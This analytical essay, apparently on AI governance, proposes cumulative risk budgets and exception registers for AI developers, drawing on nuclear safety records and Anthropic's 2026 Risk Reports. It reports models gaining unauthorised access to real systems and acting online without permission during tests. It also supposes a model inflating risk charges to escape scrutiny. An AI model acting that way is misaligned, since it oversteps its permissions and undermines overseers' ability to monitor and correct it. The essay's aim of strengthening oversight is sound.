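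Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the safeguards in place. Anthropic must then either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk. This expectation doesn't apply to temporary changes. If a team renewed a two-month exception five times, the exception would last a year, and someone would have to notice that it was no longer temporary.

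| Part of a risk budget | Closest equivalent in Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The safeguards described in the previous Risk Report |
| Charge | A written account of what noteworthy deviations mean for overall risk |
| Running total | The overall risk assessment |
| Window | The three to six months between reports |
| Ceiling | No numerical limit |

Anthropic reports changes relative to its previous report, so the baseline shifts with each one. If it makes three small relaxations before one report and three more before the next, the later report only has to discuss the last three as changes. The assessment of remaining risk should still reflect all six, since it covers the current level of risk, but only if the assessors remember the first three.

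The policy has no separate procedure for approving individual deviations. A Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists four lapses from the policy's first year. It ran one set of tests three days late, and it changed some tests without updating the policy. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it may well be right, but the last two weaken the same safeguard. Poor technique makes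 a model look less capable than it is, and the margin is there partly to absorb that kind of error.

Anthropic dealt with the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse. That is a sensible reason, but the change also meant that the same delay no longer counted as a lapse. NASA could shorten its list of waivers in the same way by loosening its requirements.

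### What version 3 changed about pausing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This set a kind of ceiling on risk, although the policy gave no number for "acceptable". Version 3.0 dropped the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections.

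Anthropic now commits to delaying its work in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

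Anthropic has since used that freedom. In November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a required one, but outsiders can't predict it, and a team that wants an exception can't be told in advance how much risk would trigger a delay.

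The reasoning behind version 3 can also let risk accumulate. Suppose five developers each add 1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can correctly argue that stopping alone would remove only about a fifth of the total. The same argument applies next year and to the next model, so it never gives any developer a reason to stop. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and its policy requires explicit approval from the Board and the Trust when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed. That is a form of escalation, but a ledger kept inside one company would leave out the other four developers' risk.

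### Two ratings that rose in August

Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August then raised two of its ratings. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and press accounts give these changes:

| Threat | February | August | Reason |
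|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low | Recent cybersecurity incidents |
| Automated AI research | Low | Low, with less confidence | Models now score near the maximum on the best tests |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low | Low but not negligible | Classifiers found switched off |

Misaligned AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the higher risk rating to incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests.

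The ratings went up when the evidence got worse, as they should in a good review. But ratings like "low" can't be added together. If "low" covered anything up to 1% a year, the combined risk from four threats rated low could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4% a year. The rating also doesn't show how close a threat is to "moderate". Someone asking to relax one more safeguard could truthfully say that the rating would stay the same.

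The evidence behind a rating can also be weak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found inadequate support for the section's conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to Mowshowitz, METR has since agreed that the risk is low while questioning the method. A weakly supported rating can still be correct, but it is a poor starting point for deciding how much more risk to accept.

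### The exception that nobody granted

The change in the biological weapons rating came from a safeguard that Anthropic had relaxed without knowing it. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a technical flag meant for internal use had switched off both the biology classifiers and the logging of their alerts on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The lapse began in May 2025, lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 contractors. Outside firms recruited the contractors, and many had no screening that would have stopped even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

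Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly malicious use.

This is the double waiver from the earlier example, produced by a single setting. Blocking stops a dangerous exchange, and logging lets someone find out if blocking fails. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, someone might have found the problem in the logs within days.

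A register of approved exceptions would not have contained this one. An expiry date on the flag itself might still have helped. With a 90-day limit, the flag would have stopped working in August 2025 and the classifiers would have come back on, even though nobody knew they were off. Staff might have renewed the flag routinely to keep the contractors working, but each renewal would have been a chance to ask what it did. A developer can also check its register against its systems, much as nuclear inspectors walk through a plant looking for broken equipment. For example, a program could send harmless test questions through each platform every week to see whether the classifiers respond.

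Other incidents involved exceptions that people had granted deliberately. Anthropic sometimes evaluates its models' hacking skills with their cyber safeguards off, which is reasonable if the model can't reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a contractor's test environment was misconfigured and models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave the model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

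Reviewers could have found the problem in the second case by reading a register, because both relaxations were known and an entry for "cyber safeguards off" should list network isolation as something it relies on. In the first case, the entry would have correctly listed network isolation, but the isolation wasn't working, so someone would have had to test it before each run.

### What the register would contain

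A workable register needs one entry for each exception. Here is an invented one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement waived | Staff review flagged agent activity within one day |
| Reason | Reviewers are helping with a product launch; reviews will take two weeks |
| Owner | Head of the monitoring team |
| Expiry | 30 days from approval |
| Charge | 1 point |
| Safeguards weakened | Internal monitoring |
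| Safeguards relied on | Agent logs, kept for 90 days |

The owner has to restore the safeguard, so the field should name someone with the staff and money to do it. When the entry expires, the requirement applies again unless the owner makes a new request. The last two fields let a reviewer find interactions without modeling the whole company. A new request needs a joint assessment if it weakens a safeguard that another entry weakens or relies on.

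The account would record each exception's risk in points because AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's core damage frequency. Points must be additive, so two one-point exceptions should be about as bad as one two-point exception. Many risk scores are not additive, because a "4" on a five-step scale may be a hundred times worse than a "2". Reviewers could keep points consistent by agreeing on a few reference cases beforehand and scoring each new request by comparison with them.

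A ceiling on the points in force at one time does not limit how long they stay in force. The register therefore also needs a limit on the total over a period, such as 60 point-months in any twelve months. That allows an average of five points, so a developer could have ten in force for a busy quarter but not all year.

Someone other than the person requesting an exception must control the ceiling on total risk. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could keep the register of exceptions and approve requests that fit under the ceiling. The Board already approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it could set the ceiling the same way. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the Board receives quarterly updates on those reports. It would make sense for staff to report unregistered exceptions through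 the same channel.

### Eight exceptions and a ceiling of ten

Suppose a developer has set its ceiling at ten points and has received these requests over several months:

| Exception | Safeguard weakened | Charge on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A vetted vaccine laboratory uses a model without the biology classifier | Misuse filters | 1 |
| Testers run a model with its cyber safeguards off | Cyber safeguards | 1 |
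| One engineer checks changes to a test tool instead of two | Code review | 1 |
| A research cluster gets security patches two weeks late | Patching | 1 |
| An old server stores data without encryption | Encryption | 1 |
| A minor model update gets a shorter red-teaming exercise | Testing before release | 1 |
| Staff review flagged agent activity after two weeks | Internal monitoring | 1 |
| One team keeps its agent logs for 7 days instead of 90 | Internal monitoring | 1 |

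The charges sum to eight, so all the requests seem to fit with two points to spare. The last two, however, both weaken internal monitoring. Late review is tolerable if the logs are still there when the reviewer arrives, and short-lived logs are tolerable if someone reads them the next day. With both exceptions in force, the logs disappear a week before anyone looks at them, and that team's agents are in effect unmonitored. If reviewers judge the pair to be worth five points together, the total is

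6 × 1 + 5 = 11,

which is over the ceiling.

If the request about the logs came last, when the ledger stood at seven, a reviewer who considered it alone would charge one point. The register's last two fields would instead lead the reviewer to assess the pair together and charge four, because the pair counts for five points and one of those is already on the ledger.

The team can still get most of what it wants. If it keeps the logs for 21 days, reviewers will be able to read them, the pair of exceptions may count for about two points again, and the total will be eight. Alternatively, the monitoring team could go back to daily review first, which would remove one exception and leave a total of seven with the short-lived logs in place. Closing an unrelated exception would only bring the total to exactly ten. Scoring the pair together therefore also helps the team see which repair to make first.

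The figure of five is the reviewers' judgement. If they had chosen three, the total would have been nine and the request would have passed. But they had to consider the combined effect of the two exceptions, and their answer is in the register, where anyone who doubts it can challenge it.

### Why the ceiling has to come first

Anthropic found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid and has moved towards asking whether a developer can make a strong argument that its systems are safe. An argument can address circumstances that a list didn't anticipate. But requests for exceptions also come with arguments, and people rarely submit weak ones. A reviewer who has read a good argument for each of eight exceptions still knows very little about whether it is safe to grant all of them together.

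AI systems make this worse by making good arguments easy to produce. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the requests they should refuse. If they receive 20 such requests a year, they make one mistake. If staff and agents can have a model draft a well-written case in a minute, and the number rises to 400, reviewers make 20 mistakes at the same error rate. With a ceiling of ten points, no more than ten one-point exceptions can be in force at once, however many requests arrive and however well written they are. Reviewers can look up whether room remains without judging the argument.

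There is some evidence that models are good at justifying departures from rules. Anthropic attributes the summer's hacking incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" by its models and partly to its own security failures. A model that can reason its way past a restriction could probably write a persuasive request to lift one. Anthropic's policy addresses a similar risk by recommending very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might be able to manipulate the evidence.

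AI reviewers can also be useful. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment, with access to internal messages and source code. Clubic reports that the model took 24 minutes and judged the section honest, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because the data-exclusion mechanism cited there had repeatedly failed. Companies should keep getting this kind of criticism, but they should probably be more cautious about relying on a model's reassurance. For example, any conversation Sonnet 5 missed when it searched the contractors' exchanges would make the gap look safer than it was.

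The ceiling loses most of its value if the reviewer can set it while considering a request. A reviewer who has just agreed that an exception is worth having will find it easy to agree to a higher ceiling. A rule that any increase takes effect only with the next Risk Report would separate the two decisions. Truly urgent cases could go to a separate exception account, like the one for agents' purchases. When the ledger is full, a fixed ceiling also means the requester has to name an open exception that the company should close to make room. The requester could still argue for a lower charge, which a ceiling does nothing to prevent.

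### A budget for each component

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more formal budget for an AI system in use. They define its risk as the expected harm over a period,

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω),

where ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) its probability and L(ω) the size of the harm. They divide R approximately into the risks from the system's datasets, hardware and models, and give each a budget:

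R_D ≤ B_D, R_H ≤ B_H, R_M ≤ B_M.

The total budget B is the sum of the three component budgets. Keeping every component within its own budget is stricter than keeping the total below B. With budgets of 3, 3 and 4, for example, risks of 5, 1 and 1 add up to 7, which is under the total of 10, but the datasets' risk of 5 exceeds their budget of 3. A register could set separate limits in the same way. A limit of three points on internal monitoring would have blocked the request about the logs even without the other six exceptions.

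Nobody can observe these component risks directly, so CENTRY estimates them from the AI system's behaviour. It predicts what the system will do and, when the behaviour differs from the prediction, takes this as evidence that something has changed. It then infers which component is probably responsible and can restrict the use of a dataset, some hardware or a model. It aims to keep all three risks within budget over a set number of future steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure. Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY achieves this under certain assumptions, including that its estimates of the chance of a violation are well calibrated and that the available restrictions are sufficient. They describe the three-way split as a first approximation. The split does not assume that the components are independent, and any interaction between them is counted in one component's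 share or another's.

Unlike a register, CENTRY would detect a relaxed safeguard only if the AI system's behaviour changed, because it treats the system as a black box and has no access to its safeguards. When Sonnet 5 later reviewed about 133 million exchanges from the eleven-month gap, it flagged only 1,197, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, so the behaviour might not have looked surprising. CENTRY is better suited to detecting unrecorded relaxations that do change behaviour. It keeps its inferences about the cause of an incident provisional until later evidence supports them, which stops it from learning from its own guesses. A register could usefully mark its charges provisional in the same way.

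### The case for judgement without numbers

Most of the risk estimates in such a register would be guesses. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often a contractor will exploit a missing classifier, and that rate can change overnight if an attacker learns about the gap. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions even of the safety margin in its own tests. A total of eight against a limit of ten might reassure managers more than the underlying guesses justify.

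The contractor gap also shows a case where judgement worked better than bookkeeping would have. Once Anthropic had fixed the flag, a register would have removed the gap's points and the total would have fallen. Anthropic instead raised its rating, reasoning that one undiscovered problem made others like it more likely. That reasoning is sound, but it concerns exceptions that nobody has found and so cannot be entered. A register could hold two or three points in reserve for them and increase the reserve after each such discovery, but someone would still have to judge how large the reserve should be.

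A ceiling may also fail if the company was never going to respect it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, concludes that on balance it is better for a developer to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If a developer raised its ceiling every time a launch was at stake, staff would learn to treat it as a formality, and they might stop reporting exceptions to the register if they made the total look bad.

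A developer could instead set a ceiling in words, requiring the Board's approval for any exception that would move a threat's rating above "low" and having reviewers read the full list of open exceptions before deciding. This needs no points, and it lets an expert refuse a request because the combination looks wrong. It works well for an exception big enough to change a rating. In the logs example, a reviewer would have to notice that the logs could be deleted before the late review reached them, and then be willing to say that a one-month change for one team had made a company-wide rating untrue.

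## Where does the accounting break?

The total in a cumulative risk budget depends on the risk that people estimate for each exception. Nuclear power provides the best test of such estimates because reactors have run for decades and some have melted down.

### Calculated and observed accidents

By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight accidents in that time in which a significant amount of fuel melted, three of them at Fukushima in 2011, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The manufacturers Areva and Westinghouse had calculated less than one per million reactor-years for their latest designs.

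The comparison is a little unfair, since none of the eight accidents involved those designs. Raju allowed for progress by letting the true rate fall with experience, by a factor of up to 50, and still put the chance that it had reached the manufacturers' figures below one in a billion. Calculations for ordinary plants give a fairer comparison. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, puts these between one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years and one per 100,000, but he counts 11 partial or total melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. Rose and Sweeting (2016) arrive at one per 3,704.

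The counts differ partly because the IAEA publishes no list of accidents, so analysts compile their own. The choice of list affects whether bad luck can explain the gap. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts as few as three core damage events. The last column below shows how likely at least that many accidents would be if the true rate were one per 10,000 reactor-years and accidents were independent.

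| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest, with Fukushima as one event | 3 | 15,000 | 19% |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Lévêque | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 2.7 million |

Luck is therefore a plausible explanation only if we use the narrowest count of accidents and the highest calculated frequencies. At a frequency of one per 100,000, the chance of even three accidents would have been about 1 in 2,000. The last two rows somewhat overstate the case against luck, because Fukushima's three meltdowns shared a cause.

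Lévêque also considers missing scenarios and wrong inputs, and Fukushima is an example of both. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and the tsunami flooded its backup generators, leaving it without power for 11 days, while safety assessments generally assume that power returns within 24 hours. Raju points out that 12 of the 13 generators failed together. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, that would happen about once in 100 billion years. As for the inputs, Japanese modellers had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than 1 in 50,000 a year, but historical research suggests there have been six on that coast since 869, or about one every 190 years.

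Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that core damage frequency calculations are bound to come out too low because they cannot represent a dependence between the event that starts an accident and the safeguards against it. PRA specialists reply, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) report in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, that the method is sound but has been applied too narrowly, since many assessments cover only internal faults or normal operation. That may be right, but the risk counted against a budget still leaves out floods if it comes from an assessment that covers only internal faults.

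If every charge were too low by the same factor, an organisation could correct for this by lowering its ceiling by that factor, but the errors probably vary. The charge for a missing generator might be accurate for ordinary breakdowns and far too low for floods, while the charge for a stuck valve is about right. The organisation would then favour exceptions whose risk it had underestimated.

The uncertainty about a single plant is also large. A 1990 NRC study used expert judgement to estimate a 90% range of 6.8 to 130 core melts per million reactor-years for two reactors at Surry in Virginia. Lévêque suggests that the observed rate of accidents falls within this range, but he miscalculated the upper limit as one accident per 769 reactor-years instead of one per 7,700.

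### Checking the charges against near misses

Core melts are too rare to show whether the risk charged to a budget for any one exception was correct, so the best available check is to compare the charges with lesser events. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program calculates how close each significant event at an American reactor came to damaging the core. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists 74 precursors (near misses above a set risk threshold) for 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. He finds no upward trend and no sign that the growing use of risk calculations in regulation has had a harmful cumulative effect.

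This is the best available evidence that the nuclear industry's form of accounting has not gone badly wrong in practice, but it is weaker than it looks because two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total risk. If the risk from the other 72 had doubled, the total would have risen by 35%, roughly the same as adding one more large event. The NRC also scores the precursors with risk models, so the check can show that pumps fail more often than expected but is less likely to reveal an accident sequence that nobody has modelled.

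AI developers have no comparable record. Suppose a developer counts an exception against its risk budget as a 0.1% chance of misuse per week. After 100 weeks without misuse, it can be 95% confident only that the weekly chance is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 weeks without misuse, or 58 years, and the models and attackers would have changed many times by then.

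The developer could still keep a list of near misses. If the charges in its ledger imply one serious near miss every two years and it has six in one year, the charges are too low. This works only if staff look for near misses and agree beforehand on what counts as one.

Wrong estimates also affect case-by-case review. A reviewer who has never heard of a 10-metre wave will approve the generator outage with or without a risk budget. But a reviewer can refuse a request because the estimate seems weak, while a budget may turn the same estimate into a precise-looking entry that nobody questions again.

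### Approving the underestimates

Even when risk estimates are honest and correct on average across all requests, the ledger can understate the risk an organisation accepts. Suppose an organisation receives 100 requests that each carry 2 points of risk, and each is equally likely to be estimated at 1 point or 3. If it approves only the requests estimated at 1, it records about 50 points but takes on about 100.

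Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. People who pick the options with the best estimates should expect disappointment even if no estimate is biased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its error is favourable. The effect grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the chosen option's estimate is about 0.85 standard deviations too good with three options and about 2 with thirty.

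A budget can increase the error in each charge. Suppose 100 requests each carry 10 points of risk, the estimates scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and managers approve the requests with the lowest estimates first. If the ceiling leaves room for 50 requests, their estimates average about 8.4. If it leaves room for only 10, they average about 6.5. Under the tighter ceiling, less risk goes uncounted overall (about 35 points, against 80), but the average charge understates the true risk by more (about 3.5 points, against 1.6).

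Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what is typical. If past requests had an average true charge μ and a variance τ² around it, and estimates have an error variance σ², the best guess for a request with estimate x is

(τ²x + σ²μ) ÷ (τ² + σ²).

With an average of 3 and equal variances, a request estimated at 1 should go on the ledger at 2. In the first example the true charges do not vary, so τ² is zero and every request should be entered at 2, whatever its estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of their simulation results, but not the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The problem is therefore worst when many similar requests arrive, such as dozens of near-identical applications to use a model without its biology classifier.

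An AI developer will rarely know μ or τ². It can instead have someone who has not seen the first estimates re-estimate the risk of a random sample of approved exceptions. In the first example, each second estimate would be 1 or 3 with equal chance. Ten of them would average about 2, which would show that the ledger's total of 50 points should be closer to 100. This check fails if the second estimator shares the first one's mistaken assumptions.

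Case-by-case review has the same problem. A reviewer who approves any request that scores below 2 will let through the same 50 and is less likely to discover the error, because nobody adds up either total.

### Exceptions that nobody entered

A ledger covers only the exceptions that someone knows about. Of the ten precursors that Hunter lists for 2024, eight involved degraded equipment, and the shortest of these lasted 92 days. At Catawba in South Carolina, a failed ventilation fan controller left an emergency generator impaired for 274 days. A relief valve at South Texas may have been out of order for a year. The fixed time limits for repairs are typically a few days, so the operators presumably didn't know about these faults. Each of the eight added at least one in a million to the chance of core damage, enough on its own to reach the yearly ceiling in the first pump example, though some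 of the figures are preliminary.

Some of these conditions never appeared in the usual reports either. Operators must report certain events to the NRC, but the agency learned of a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana without such a report. At Sequoyah in Tennessee, inspectors decided that a generator failure was not due to any lapse by the operator, so their process, which covers only such lapses, produced no final risk figure. A separate analysis put the added chance of core damage at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

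Incidents at AI developers in 2026 show the same pattern. No one granted an exception for the flag that switched off Anthropic's biology classifiers for eleven months, or for the test environments that turned out to have access to real computer systems. With a register, reviewers can at least count such a gap against the budget afterwards. If they scored the classifier gap at five points, it would have used 55 point-months, almost all of the 60 allowed per year in the invented register.

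However, if back-dating the charge for an old misconfiguration uses up most of a team's allowance for the year, the team will learn not to look for others. The organisation should therefore charge discoveries to a central reserve instead of to the team that reports them. If a team deliberately hid an exception, the charge should go to that team.

Auditors can also estimate how many exceptions are still missing from the record, the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one audit finds 12 unrecorded exceptions and an independent audit finds 10, 6 of which the first also found. The second audit caught half of the first audit's exceptions, so it probably catches about half of all unrecorded exceptions, which suggests a total of 20. The two audits found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher because audits tend to miss the same things,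 such as informal shortcuts that leave no trace in any system.

Missing entries also undermine case-by-case review, which depends on someone making a request and leaves auditors no register to check. A budget has its own danger, because managers may take a low total as evidence of safety when it partly reflects poor searching.

### Harms that don't fit on one scale

A single scale requires someone to decide how many points a leak of medical records is worth compared with an hour's outage, and there may be no good answer. Separate ledgers for each kind of harm avoid that question, and they stop a company from accepting more risk of leaking records because it fixed a billing fault. But separate ledgers can hide a poor overall state. A company at 90% of each of its limits for money, data, availability and legal exposure has broken none of them, although most people would call its position worse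 than that of a company at 101% of one limit and 10% of the rest.

Rare catastrophes are even harder to account for. Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 nuclear accidents and incidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage. The damage from the larger accidents since 1980 fits a distribution with an infinite mean. Actual losses are finite, but the average of past accidents is a poor guide to future ones. One more event can change it completely, so a charge based on average loss is unreliable in the cases that matter most.

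Very different exceptions can also have the same expected loss. A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $1 million. A large company can survive losing $10 million, and over many such gambles its total losses will be close to the expected amount, but no company can pay for a $1 trillion loss. An outsider might reasonably object to the second exception even if it fit easily within the company's risk budget.

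The best reply is to keep some actions outside the budget. Nuclear plants do this when they refuse to apply calculated repair times to a safety system that can no longer do its job. An AI developer could forbid anyone to run a model with its cyber safeguards off on a network connected to the internet, however little of the budget was in use. A good prohibition names something staff can recognise without estimating anything. A ban on exceptions with "catastrophic potential" would fail this test, because almost any exception has some tiny chance of leading to catastrophe, so people would argue over the probability again.

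Some prohibitions will turn out to be wrong in an unforeseen emergency, so a developer should probably have few of them and review them when no request is pending. Case-by-case review handles different kinds of harm better than a budget does, since a reviewer can refuse a request without converting anything into points. But it is no better at handling catastrophes, because a reviewer faced with a persuasive case and a very small probability of disaster may well approve the request.

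### Treating the ceiling as an allowance

People who are given a risk budget may conclude that it is fine to use all of it. In safety work, Google's attitude to unused error budgets would turn the limit into a target.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when the risk is already below a set ceiling. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may omit a precaution only if the effort or expense would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a developer has exceptions totalling four points under a ceiling of ten, and could remove one point with two days' work. The budget gives the developer no reason to do the work, but the British duty would require it unless two days was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

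The duty can also leave the total risk too high, because it weighs each precaution only against the risk that precaution removes. If each of the chemical plant's fifty exceptions were very expensive to repair, the operator might show that every repair was disproportionate, and the plant would still run a one-in-twenty risk that a ceiling on total risk would not have allowed.

Cumulative budgets and case-by-case review work well together, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive already combines them in a way. It generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, whatever it would cost to reduce, and expects employers below that level to keep reducing the risk where practicable. A developer could copy this by requiring a reason for every exception, even when plenty of the budget remains, and by not letting teams carry unused points into the next window.

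Cutting the ceiling whenever the total falls would prevent slack from building up, but it would also give teams good reason to keep a few exceptions open. They would know that a quiet year would shrink their allowance.

In case-by-case review, entitlement comes from precedent. Someone who received an exception last year expects it again, and a reviewer who values consistency will find it awkward to refuse.

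### Arguing about the price

Once a ceiling is fixed, someone who wants an exception can, without being dishonest, gain more by changing the amount of risk charged to the budget, the category or the ceiling than by arguing for the exception itself.

The amount of risk counted against a budget depends on which single number represents each uncertain estimate. Callan noted that the mean of a typical PRA result lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile, because a few very bad possibilities pull it up. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long upper tail), the mean is between 1.7 and 4.1 times the median. Switching from means to medians would then reduce the risk counted for each exception by that factor, even if the analyst had a reasonable motive, such as keeping extreme cases from distorting the estimate. The ceiling would stay the same but allow much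 more risk. Callan recommended means partly because the NRC had set its safety goals with means in mind.

The accounting can also break when events are reclassified. In November 2023, staff at the Dresden plant in Illinois found air in the pipe of an emergency cooling system, declared the system out of service and cleared the air 38 minutes after discovering it. A contractor later calculated that the system would have worked anyway, and the plant withdrew its report. The contractor was probably right, and the NRC's analysts agreed that the event was not a precursor. But a plant has a reason to pay for such a study only when an entry counts against it. Few would commission one to check whether a system recorded as working would have failed. Such corrections will therefore tend to lower the total, even if each one is accurate.

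AI systems add to this pressure, since a team can have a model write a competent case for lowering an exception's score as easily as a case for an exception. Changing the scores or the ceiling also has a larger effect. In the register with a ceiling of ten, a persuasive request gains one exception. A persuasive argument that late security patches should count for half a point instead of a full point makes room for twice as many of them, and the change applies to every later request. Raising the ceiling to twelve benefits every future applicant.

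A conflict of interest arises when the AI system itself benefits from an exception, as it might from an exception to the monitoring of its own activity. The agent budget described earlier prevents the agent from setting its own prices, but Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that this protection also relies on the software around each tool and the records of who each agent works for. If a company's agents maintain that software, they can again influence their own prices.

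One useful rule lets an AI system's argument raise a charge but never lower one without independent evidence. However, a high charge can also serve a system's interests. A model that wanted to avoid scrutiny could argue for a very high charge on any test that switches off its safeguards to see how it behaves, so that the test would no longer fit in the budget.

Keeping two sets of risk values side by side is probably more robust. When a developer changes the risk it assigns to exceptions, it can keep calculating the total under the old values for a year. If the total is 8 under the new values and 13 under the old, the Board can see that the change in values accounts for the difference. The people who set the values should also not know which requests are waiting. Outside scrutiny helps as well. Lévêque doubts that wishful choices by the nuclear industry explain the gap between its calculations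 and the accident record, because safety authorities and independent experts have examined those calculations for years.

Persuasion affects case-by-case review more directly because the argument decides the outcome. But a successful applicant gets only one exception, and the next applicant has to start again. Under a budget, one successful argument about how to score risk can weaken the control for everyone, and the change may look like a technical matter that needs no senior approval.

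### Refusals that make things worse

Refusing an exception can add more risk than granting it, as in the earlier comparison with shutting down a reactor. Suppose engineers need to switch off an AI developer's monitoring system for two hours to install a security patch. The outage adds 0.2 units of risk, but the ledger has room for only 0.1 until next month. Each day without the patch adds 0.05 units because an attacker could exploit the flaw. Waiting 30 days would add 1.5 units, over seven times the risk of the outage, and the ledger would not include any of it.

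Charging nothing when refusing an exception is clearly more dangerous than granting it, recording both risk estimates, and never giving credit is a better rule than charging the difference between the estimates. In this case the difference is −1.3, which would create a credit that makes room for unrelated exceptions with no safety benefit.

Even that rule invites abuse, because almost anyone can describe a worse alternative. A product team could claim customers denied a model without classifiers will turn to a less careful competitor, and nobody could check. The concession should therefore cover only dangers within the organisation's own systems, and someone other than the applicant should estimate them. Uncertain cases should go to a senior manager who can decide quickly enough for a two-hour patch.

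Case-by-case review has an advantage here because a reviewer can directly compare granting the exception with refusing it, as NRC staff do when a storm threatens the power grid. Reviewers under either system may still lean towards refusal, since an accident during an approved exception can be traced to whoever approved it, while an accident after a refusal usually can't be traced to whoever refused.

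A risk budget should show the risk that safety work adds while it is under way, even if the work improves safety in the end. At Watts Bar in Tennessee in May 2024, one of two parallel cooling trains was out of service for planned maintenance when an operator mistakenly closed a valve on the other, leaving the reactor without either for four minutes. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, workers replacing a pump in July 2022 left a nut too tight because their instructions omitted a step from the manufacturer, and the pump overheated about a month later. The budget entry for a repair should therefore stay open until someone has tested the equipment, and it should name the safeguards that nobody may touch in the meantime.
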